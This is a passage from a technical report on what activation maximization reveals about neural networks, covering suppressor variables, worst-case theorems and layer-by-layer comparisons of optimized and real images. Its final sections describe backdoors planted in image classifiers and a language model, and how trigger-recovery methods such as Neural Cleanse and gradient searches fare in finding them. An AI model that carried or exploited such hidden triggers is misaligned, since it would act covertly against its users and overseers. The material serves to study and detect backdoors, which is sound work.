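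The conversion needs the covariance of the data, which activation maximization never uses. Suppose that in a second set of recordings the noise is independent between the channels, with a variance of 0.1 in each, and an earthquake adds (0.52, −0.48). The best weights are still (5.24, −4.76), accuracy is still 87%, and the optimized input is still (0.74, −0.67). Here the optimized input accurately shows what an earthquake looks like, but neither it nor the weights can distinguish this case from the first.

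If the earthquakes stayed the same but the shared noise moved the two channels in opposite directions, the best weights would be (5.24, 4.76), and the second component of the optimum would change sign. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that interference largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. Filters and patterns have the same shape if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but successive samples of a seismogram tend to rise and fall together.

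The distinction also matters when removing information from data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to the activity inside a network and shows that removing the filter direction leaves information that another linear detector can recover, while removing the pattern direction does not. In the two-channel example, removing the direction of the optimized input from every recording would still leave a new detector 59% accurate. Removing the direction of the signal would reduce accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing.

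### Does cancelling noise count as use?

A channel like the second one, which carries no signal but helps to cancel noise in another, is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to interpret the blood pressure reading.

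They argue that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. In their simplest case, the first measurement is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. The model's output, $x_1 + x_2$, equals $y$, so it is statistically independent of $x_2$. If something in the world changes $x_2$, then $x_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same.

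The disagreement is over which change to consider. Suppose a pump shakes two sensors, and a detector uses the second sensor to cancel the pump's hum perfectly. Switching off the pump would not affect the score, but unplugging the second sensor would ruin the detector. This report's definition of a used feature holds the other measurements fixed, which corresponds to unplugging the sensor, so it counts suppressors as used. That definition is appropriate for describing a classifier but would be a poor choice for deciding where earthquakes leave traces.

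Perturbation tests don't remove the ambiguity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, just as deleting a signal does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this result for two common tests, deleting pixels and shuffling a feature's values, whereas the pattern correctly gives the suppressor no importance. Relevance propagation, the attribution method that Majstorović and colleagues compare with their optimal waveforms, can also assign importance to suppressors, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that a highlighted feature belongs to the earthquake. The difference has practical consequences in hiring, for example, where a model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be exploiting that information or removing the influence of sex from another measurement.

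### High scores where there are no data

The optimum of the two-channel detector looks wrong but is faithful to the detector. The opposite happened with the measurement $b$ in the earlier invented detector, which dominated the optimum although the detector never used it on real recordings. To see how often a search would be misled in this way, consider the similar function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) + 10 \max(0, x_2 - 3)$$

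and suppose that $x_2$ always lies between −1 and 1 in real recordings. The second term is then zero for every one of them, so the detector uses only $x_1$. If each measurement may range from −5 to 5 in the search, the optimum is (5, 5), with a score of 25. Of this, 20 comes from $x_2$, through a response that real data never trigger.

Gradient ascent would not always find this optimum. From random starting points in the box, 10% of searches reach (5, 5). Another 40% raise only $x_1$, to 5, for a score of 5, and 10% raise only $x_2$, for a score of 20. The other 40% start where the function is flat and never move. A careful researcher might run the search ten times and keep the best result, which would be (5, 5) about 65% of the time. The runs that correctly single out $x_1$ score only 5, so a more thorough search here gives a less accurate picture of what the detector uses.

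Geirhos and colleagues built a response of this kind into ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They added units with a threshold so high that no training image activated them. Optimized images produce much stronger activity than photographs, so they activated the new units, which then dominated the search. All 512 optimized images for one layer became nearly identical, yet the network's accuracy did not change.

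Ordinary training can leave unintended responses without any tampering. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise. As in Toms's network, each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the first-layer weights. If a measurement is zero in every training example, its weights therefore keep the random values they had before training. The same applies to any direction in which the data don't vary. With high probability, the gradient in the unused directions at any point where data can lie is at least

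$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ units are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are unused. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the bound is 0.35 however long training lasts. An optimized input would be likely to contain random structure left over from before training.

The theorem requires directions in which the data don't vary at all, and it covers only two-layer networks in which training adjusts the first layer. Real images nearly meet the first condition. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in a standard set of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. They also showed that smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights weaken the leftover response. This is consistent with the realistic temperature maps that Toms obtained with a strong penalty on large weights.

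### A cue that the optimum leaves out

An optimum can also omit a feature that matters. Suppose a detector computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures how P-like an arrival is and $x_2$ how S-like. The detector uses both cues, because some recordings contain a clear P wave and others only a clear S wave. If we limit the input's length to 5, the optimum is either (5, 0) or (0, 5), each of which leaves out one cue entirely. Dividing the energy equally between the cues would lower the score from 5 to about 3.5.

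If each cue may instead range independently from 0 to 5, any input with at least one cue at 5 is optimal. A search raises whichever cue is larger at the start and leaves the other at its starting value in the final picture. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) warns of a similar problem in experiments on living neurons. A neuron's response may form a ridge, along which many different stimuli are equally effective, and a single "optimal stimulus" then hides the others.

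Repeated searches from different starting points would reveal both cues in this example. But if the detector computed $\max(x_1, 0.9x_2)$, the best input of length 5 would be (5, 0), with a score of 5, while searches that found the second cue would stop at 4.5. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring input would miss the second cue.

### What the maximum and minimum determine

Geirhos and colleagues asked how much we can infer about a function from its extremes. They considered functions that take $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 as input and output a number between 0 and 1. The user knows the function's exact maximum and minimum over all permitted inputs, and an input at which each occurs, which is more than activation maximization provides. The user may apply any rule to turn these four facts into a guess about the whole function.

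One rule is to guess, for every input, the value halfway between the function's minimum and maximum. This guess is never wrong by more than half the function's range, as their Proposition 1 states. The rule ignores where the maximum is, so it doesn't use the optimized input.

Their Theorem 1 shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule $D$ and any function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with the same four facts for which

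$$\max_x \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Two simple functions are enough for the proof. Suppose the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$ and the maximum is 1 at $x = 1$. One function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, then rises linearly to 1. The other rises linearly to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any guess of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a small ReLU network can compute either exactly, so knowing that a function has these properties doesn't reduce this worst-case error.

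Theorem 2 covers a more modest aim, predicting whether the output for a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The same two functions show that no rule can guarantee even this. Geirhos and colleagues summarize their results for different kinds of function roughly as follows:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value for any new input? | Can the user tell whether that value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
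|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data distribution as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
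| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its minimum and its maximum, but the user may still be wrong by a quarter of the range. A limit on the slope can help more. If a function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, both functions from the proof are possible.

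### Why a linear function can stay hidden

Linear functions fail this test, even though the optimum of the two-channel detector gave the direction of its weights exactly. The difference is in the constraint set. Suppose each channel of that detector can range from −1 to 1. The weighted sum is highest at the corner (1, −1), where it is 10, and lowest at (−1, 1), where it is −10. A detector with the weights (9.9, −0.1) has the same maximum and minimum at the same corners. But for a recording of (1, 1), the original detector's sum is 0.48 and the other's is 9.8.

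A corner reveals only the signs of the weights, so the optimum for a linear detector with 1,500 inputs would not show which samples matter most. If the input vector's length is limited instead, the optimum points along the weights, and the maximum score gives their size. In the two-channel case, multiplying (0.74, −0.67) by the maximum score of 7.08 recovers (5.24, −4.76). A penalty on energy also preserves the weights' direction, because $w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ is highest at $x = w / 2\lambda$. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception. It doesn't extend to deep networks, which are linear only within limited regions.

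Their proof for linear functions makes a small error in treating a two-input function as recoverable whenever its minimum is at (0, 0). The functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Correcting this error slightly strengthens their negative conclusion.

Maximizing a logit is also ambiguous, even with a limit on the input's length, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes none of the probabilities (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*). Suppose the two-channel detector has an earthquake logit of $5.24x_1 - 4.76x_2$, leaving out the constant, and a noise logit of 0. Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the earthquake logit to $5.24x_1 + 5.24x_2$ and moves its optimum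 of length 1 from (0.74, −0.67) to (0.71, 0.71), yet the detector assigns every recording the same probability as before. In a two-class detector, maximizing the difference between the logits avoids this problem, although the resulting input may merely be very unlike noise.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over inputs. Activation maximization then finds the inputs where this implicit density is highest for the class. Ordinary training doesn't require the density to match real data, so they conclude that the resulting images may be of limited use for interpreting a classifier. They also conjecture that training often produces a partial match by accident, which would explain why gradients in real networks have so much recognizable structure.

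### Guarantees and typical networks

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern the worst case. For every function on which a rule works, there is another on which it fails, but training might hardly ever produce the second. The researchers accept that their results don't rule this out, but reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that estimating how often it does would require a much better theory of how networks learn.

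The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. The theorems count an error at any permitted input, and most permitted images are static, for which nobody needs predictions. A user who cares only about photographs or real seismograms has an easier task. The result for trained networks also assumes idealized training, with data spread evenly over all possible inputs. The two functions in the proof come from different data, so anyone with examples from either dataset could tell the functions apart.

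The theorems establish that an optimized input is never sufficient evidence by itself of how a network treats real inputs. A researcher also needs a premise, such as that the network is nearly linear over the relevant range or that it processes optimized and real inputs in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues tested the second premise on an ordinary network. The theorems give no reason to think that such premises are usually false.

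### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives more direct evidence about typical networks. It proves that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually makes a ReLU network almost certain of some class. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. An input that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class whose logit grows fastest eventually leads by an ever larger margin. If one logit is $3\alpha$ and the other $2\alpha$ for an input scaled by $\alpha$, the leading class has a probability of 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$.

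The proof requires that no two logits grow at exactly the same rate in such a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on random, blurred noise images within that range. Near each noise image, they then searched for the image with the highest confidence in any class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, they multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until the confidence reached 99.9%.

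| Training images | Test error | Mean confidence on noise | Mean confidence after the search | Median factor needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5% | 46% | 100% | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 3.5% | 72% | 100% | 28.1 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8.9% | 83% | 100% | 8.1 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 32.0% | 61% | 100% | 9.9 |

The search is a form of activation maximization that targets the probability. It always succeeded, but the resulting images did not resemble the training data. When Hein and colleagues moved the scaled images back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of them in every dataset.

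They then trained new networks to be uncertain about noise and about the most confidently classified images near it. Mean confidence after the search fell to between 1% and 16%, while test error changed by less than half a percentage point. Like the pairs of functions in the theorems, two trained networks can be almost equally accurate on real images but respond in opposite ways to optimized ones.

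*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, by contrast, that predictions across eight image and text datasets usually became more cautious as the inputs became less like the training data. For example, when a classifier was shown increasingly rotated or noisy digits, its predictions moved towards the frequency of each class in training, which is what it would predict without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activity in the later layers, so the network's constant terms had more influence on the output.

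These findings are compatible because the two groups chose their inputs differently. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs that nobody had selected for their effect on the network, and they mention adversarial inputs as an exception to the trend. Activation maximization searches for such exceptions. A network may have low confidence on nearly all unfamiliar inputs and still have high confidence on the few that a search finds.

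The limit on the search often decides how extreme those inputs are. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about layered networks in which every unit's output rises with its input and no layer has more units than the one before. If the weights are also non-degenerate, the gradient is never zero, so the optimum lies on the edge of the constraint set. If the constraint limits energy, the optimum uses all the energy allowed. Many image classifiers don't meet these conditions, because their early layers have more units than the input and their ReLUs have flat regions. Still, the result explains why a search so often ends at the limit, as it did with the two-channel detector at length 5.

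A different design can prevent high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that networks whose units respond only near training examples give all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a ReLU network an extra class that dominates the others far from the data. Neither design would help with the two-channel detector at length 1, where the optimized input is an ordinary recording and the error is mistaking the filter for the signal.

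## Whether synthetic and real inputs are processed alike inside a network

An optimized input can explain how a network handles real data only if the network processes both in much the same way. This assumption fails completely in networks like the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues altered, where optimized inputs have nothing to do with behaviour on real data. The researchers then compared an unaltered network's responses to real and optimized images, layer by layer, to look for a milder version of the same problem.

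### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues optimized images for the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier with 138 layers and sub-layers. Units in the middle of a network have no class labels, so it is harder to choose real images to compare with their optimized images.

An image produces a list of activations in each layer, with one number per unit. If two images activate the same units, their lists should rise and fall together. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In each layer, they averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

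- two real images of the same class, such as two airplanes ($r_{\text{same}}$)
- two real images of different classes, such as an airplane and a cat ($r_{\text{diff}}$)
- a real image and an optimized image for the same class ($r_{\text{opt}}$)

They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of real images from the same class and 0 that of real images from different classes:

$$S = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

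As an invented example, suppose that in a middle layer the average correlation is 0.30 between two airplane photographs, 0.20 between an airplane photograph and a cat photograph, and 0.21 between an airplane photograph and an optimized airplane image. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. If the same three correlations in a late layer are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.45, the score is 0.7.

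The largest layer produces 802,816 activations per image, and the researchers estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years. So they chose ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, left out photographs that the network misclassified, and computed only a sample of the remaining correlations.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized cat image resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. It rose only in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same overall result, so it does not depend on using ranks. The point where the rise begins is approximate because Geirhos and colleagues smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

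### What a score near zero means

Two images can have a score of 0 and still activate a layer in nearly the same way. If the correlations were 0.80 for the same class, 0.78 for different classes and 0.78 for the optimized image, the score would be 0. This is most likely in early layers, which respond to edges and colours that many classes share. The two ends of the scale are then close together, so small errors change the score a lot. With a gap of 0.015, a change of 0.01 in $r_{\text{opt}}$ moves the score by 0.67. The researchers left out layers with a gap below 0.01, and the smoothing reduces some of the remaining noise.

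The low scores in middle layers are more informative than those near the input. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they argue that it should still resemble them in layers that respond to parts of objects. The optimized images did not resemble photographs in much of that range.

Differences in layout may also lower the score. Each activation in a convolutional layer belongs to one filter at one position in the image, so two images with the same feature in different places can have a low correlation. Photographs often show one object near the middle, whereas optimized images often repeat a motif across the frame. Averaging each filter's activity over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the difference is due to layout. Comparisons inside an earthquake detector would need this step, because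 two similar earthquakes can begin at different points in the window and might otherwise seem to have little in common.

However, none of the three similarity measures depends on the overall strength of the activity. For example, activations of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with activations of 1, 2 and 3. Optimized images usually produce much stronger activity than photographs, so they can score high in a late layer even when their activity is far outside the normal range.

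Geirhos and colleagues treat the similarity of real images from the same class as an upper bound, but an optimized image could exceed it. Suppose a quarter of the variance in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern common to the class, and the rest is unique to that photograph. Two photographs would then have a correlation of 0.25, while an image that produced only the common pattern would have a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If optimized images were the "idealized examples" that Olah and colleagues promised, we might expect them to score above 1. Scores near 0 are therefore stronger evidence against that claim.

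### Different routes to the same feature

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this well if "how" means the sequence of steps from pixels to class. It is less clear that optimized images fail to show which features matter in the late layers, because different early activity might produce the same late feature.

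Suppose a late unit for wheels adds up the activations of four earlier units. A photograph produces activations of 4, 1, 0 and 0 in these units, and an optimized image produces 0, 0, 2 and 3. The wheel unit's total is 5 for both images, although their early activations are negatively correlated. This correlation doesn't show whether the network uses what is in the optimized image or would only accept it. If the last two early units respond to wheels seen from another angle, the optimized image shows a feature that the network uses on other photographs. If they respond to a fine pattern that photographs hardly ever contain, the network only accepts that pattern.

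Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that a synthetic and a real input can reach the same classification through different activations earlier in the network. They adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a real image or sound at one stage of a network, and called the result a model metamer. Since each stage depends only on what comes before it, all later stages matched as well, and the network classified both inputs the same way. Earlier stages generally did not match.

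Low scores in early layers therefore do not rule out a shared late feature. But the same experiments show that an input can match a real one almost exactly in a late layer and still look or sound like noise to a person. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. Performance fell as the matched stage got later, and was near chance for the latest stages. Metamers from two speech networks also became much harder to recognize. The much looser match that Geirhos and colleagues found in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the visible content of an optimized image is also what the network responds to in photographs.

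Some of the strange content in synthetic images may be specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but found that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking images.

In a parallel case from language models, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared prompts written by people with prompts that an algorithm had optimized for accuracy. It tested them on OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, which are small models by current standards. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. One optimized prompt for continents contained the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". On average, the optimized prompts produced the right answer 43% to 46% of the time, compared with about 29% for human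 prompts.

The optimized prompts also activated different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type, but only between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Among prompts of the same type, those with more overlap agreed more often on the answer, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.66. Between human and optimized prompts, the correlation was only −0.04 to 0.13. This suggests that overlap in active units is a poor guide to whether two very different inputs will produce the same output. However, overlap between types was always low, and a narrow range can itself weaken a correlation. Kervadec and colleagues optimized the prompts to produce correct answers across many examples rather than to drive one unit as high as possible.

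To find out whether a network also uses the units that an optimized image activates to classify real images, researchers need to intervene on those units. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does something similar with partly altered photographs. It compares their activations with those of the originals, layer by layer, in ResNet50 and other networks, and separately intervenes to test whether the output depends on the activity that the two have in common. For optimized images, researchers could set the early units that these images activate most to their average values while the network processes photographs, and measure how far the class score falls. A large fall would mean that the network uses those units on photographs too, even if the overall patterns of activity differ.

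### One network and one kind of optimized image

The original test covered one network, ten classes and one standard visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test with 50 classes and 1,751 correctly classified photographs, using Pearson correlation. Ordinary optimized images again had a low correlation with photographs in most layers. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of ten classes, but both tests used the same network, Inception-V1.

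The same study shows that synthetic images can pass the test. Its researchers started from photographs and penalized changes to the activations in an early layer. On average, the resulting images matched other photographs of the class better than those photographs matched one another. Some of this success is unsurprising given the penalty, at least in early layers, although the average excluded each image's correlation with its own starting photograph. Without the penalty, the images' activations drifted away from those of natural images and towards those of ordinary optimized images, so starting from a photograph is not enough.

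Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs to test whether the optimized images failed only because they were out-of-distribution. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the training data, but standard networks classify it less accurately. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still processed much more alike than optimized and real images were, except in the last few layers.

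The researchers concluded that a simple shift in the data cannot account for the low scores. Their control is weaker than it looks, because it compares two photographs from the same unfamiliar collection, and both could activate the network in unusual but similar ways. Comparing ordinary photographs with drawings of the same objects, for example, would be more informative. The researchers also allow that optimized images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. But even if unfamiliarity fully explains the low scores, the optimized images are no better a guide to how the network processes photographs.

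There are also signs that the match in late layers is incomplete. Görgün and colleagues compared real and optimized images of five classes of dogs in the layer before the output. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the real images formed five separate clusters, while images from common Fourier-based methods collapsed onto a single point away from all of them. Such maps distort distances, so this is only a rough indication. (Some newer methods produce images that fall inside the right clusters.)

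The evidence for newer networks is less direct. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which works with the vision model DINOv3, describes unrealistic but highly activating images as a recurring problem with optimization. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) examines how one block of a language model transforms a sphere of points that passes through two activations. The output had two lobes, one for each activation, when the activations were natural, but only one lobe when they were synthetic. The block therefore responds differently around natural activations, but these synthetic activations did not come from optimized inputs, which might produce more natural ones.

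### What passing or failing the test would establish

Geirhos and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot prove that a patient is healthy. Their example is a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If the optimized image for this unit shows realistic cows on grass, it will pass the test, yet viewers may wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Any ordinary photograph of a cow would also pass, because the test measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of real images, not whether the image isolates the feature the unit responds to.

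Whether an optimized image must pass this test depends on the claim. An optimized image might contain only the red stitching of a baseball. The network may well use stitching to classify photographs, but those photographs also contain grass, gloves and hands, which activate many other units. The image could therefore score low in the middle layers even though it shows a feature the network uses. Erhan and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wanted a filter rather than a possible image. A low score is good evidence that the network does not process the optimized image like a photograph, but it does not show that every feature in the image is irrelevant to how the network classifies photographs.

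Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also suggest running the layer-by-layer test on every new visualization method.

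## Experiments in which the feature was planted

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a feature for it to find. They train a network to associate a known cue with a class, give the network to the method without any examples of the cue, and score whether the method recovers it. Security researchers call such a cue a trigger, and they call the behaviour it sets off a trojan or backdoor. Optimized images from Inception-V1 are harder to mark right or wrong, because nobody has a complete list of the features that network uses.

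Before testing any explanation, the researchers add the cue to ordinary inputs and count how often the output changes, to establish that the network uses it. If a smiley-face sticker makes a network label 96% of photographs "bullfrog", an explanation of the bullfrog class that omits the sticker is incomplete, though not necessarily wrong, because the network must also recognize real bullfrogs. The experiment therefore tests whether a method finds one feature the network uses, but not whether the network uses everything else the method shows.

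### Twelve cues in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 cues, each tied to a randomly chosen class, in a ResNet-50. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of cue | Cues | How often the cue worked on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
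| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, in which each method had only to highlight a patch already planted in a photograph. They measured how well the highlighted pixels correlated with the patch's position, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which does not use the network. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, so it is itself a perturbation test. The scoring may be slightly harsh, because an accurate map would score poorly if the network responded to only part of the patch.

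The researchers then tried to construct the cues from scratch with nine synthesis methods. Four were forms of activation maximization. They maximized either the class logit or inner units that raise it, and represented the image either as a sum of waves (the Fourier method) or as the output of a small auxiliary network. The other five searched for patches that change how the classifier labels other images. The researchers kept the ten best images from each method for each cue and showed them to 1,000 people, who had to pick the cue from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine.

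With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who failed to recognize the cue guessed at random, about 42% recognized it. The true figure may be lower, because Casper and colleagues suspect that meaningless noise sometimes resembled the right answer more than the alternatives.

Maximizing the class logit was among the best approaches when the auxiliary network generated the image, and among the worst with the Fourier method. Both methods used the same classifier and target, so the difference in what people could learn came from how each method represented the image.

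No method was generally successful with the style cues. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues trace similar failures to the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern in the input. A style changes every photograph differently, so no single patch can reproduce it.

### Planted cues behind natural ones

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up contest with the same cues. One entry beat the 49% record. The network also contained four secret cues: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

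Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry was the closest to ordinary activation maximization, identified three planted cues. They found that maximizing the logit tended to hide planted cues behind the class's stronger natural features. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the problem persisted.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose the "lawn mower" logit is $3a + b$, where $a$ measures how much an image resembles a lawn mower and $b$ how much it resembles a spoon. If the search limits the total energy $a^2 + b^2$, the logit is highest when $b$ is a third of $a$, so the spoon accounts for only a tenth of the energy. But in a kitchen photograph where $a$ is zero, the spoon may determine the class.

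Both entries that found all four cues compared the altered network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class score is to a named concept, such as "carrot", without synthesizing images. It then ranks concepts by how much this sensitivity differs between the two networks. The other trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the misclassification without resembling the target class, and looked at which classes the altered network had begun to confuse. These comparisons help because they filter out most of what the network had learned before the feature was planted. But a seismologist studying what an earthquake detector has learned usually has no second detector that lacks only the feature in question.

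### A smaller trigger than the planted one

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, had compared recovered and planted triggers in more detail in 2019. Their method searches for the smallest patch that sends nearly all images to a chosen class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $A$ overlays the pattern $\Delta$ on a real image $x$ through the mask $m$, $\ell$ is the loss for the target class $y_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the mask's size. The researchers adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of the images.

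They applied the method to six networks with planted triggers and also examined the units in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the triggers. The last column of the table shows how much the recovered trigger raised these units' activity above its level for clean images, as a share of the rise that the planted trigger caused.

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Share of the planted trigger's effect on the units |
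|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 87% |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 | 84% |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 | 68% |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 | 40% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 | 45% |

The recovered triggers were slightly more effective than the planted ones. In the four networks with the smallest planted triggers, the recovered triggers were in the right place, but some pixels were missing or a different colour. In the networks with the square and watermark triggers, the recovered triggers were elsewhere, looked different, and were about 11 and 6 times smaller, respectively.

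Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The network may not have learned the exact trigger, and the penalty on trigger size removes pixels the network doesn't need. Even a recovered trigger in the right place may therefore differ in size from the original.

The small patches recovered from the networks with the square and watermark triggers are hard to classify as either "used" or "accepted". They had no counterpart in the training data, so they count as accepted. But they also activate units that respond to the planted trigger, which suggests they work through the same backdoor. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since any image that the network assigns to the target class must activate late units that favour that class.

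### Triggers that work without matching

The gap between accepted and planted inputs was much wider in a language-model contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring and results. The organizers had trained a model to produce each of 100 target strings in response to any of ten triggers. Participants knew all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the planted triggers for the other 80. Most methods used gradients, as activation maximization does, but chose among whole tokens (words or pieces of words) because text can't change in arbitrarily small steps.

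The challenge scored two things separately. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the recovered trigger. The other, called recall, measured how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones. For target $i$ it was

$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} \max_{q} \, \text{BLEU}(q, p)$$

where $p$ stands for each of the $n$ planted triggers, $q$ for each recovered one, and BLEU for a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. A string of nonsense that produced the target perfectly would score 1 for effectiveness and 0 for recall if it shared no words with a planted trigger.

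| Method | Does the trigger work? | Does it match a planted one? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another gradient-based search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's triggers worked almost perfectly but matched the planted ones hardly better than random sentences did. A better search had made the triggers far more effective but not meaningfully closer to the planted ones. As a description of what the model had learned to respond to, the winning strings would have been wrong in nearly every word.

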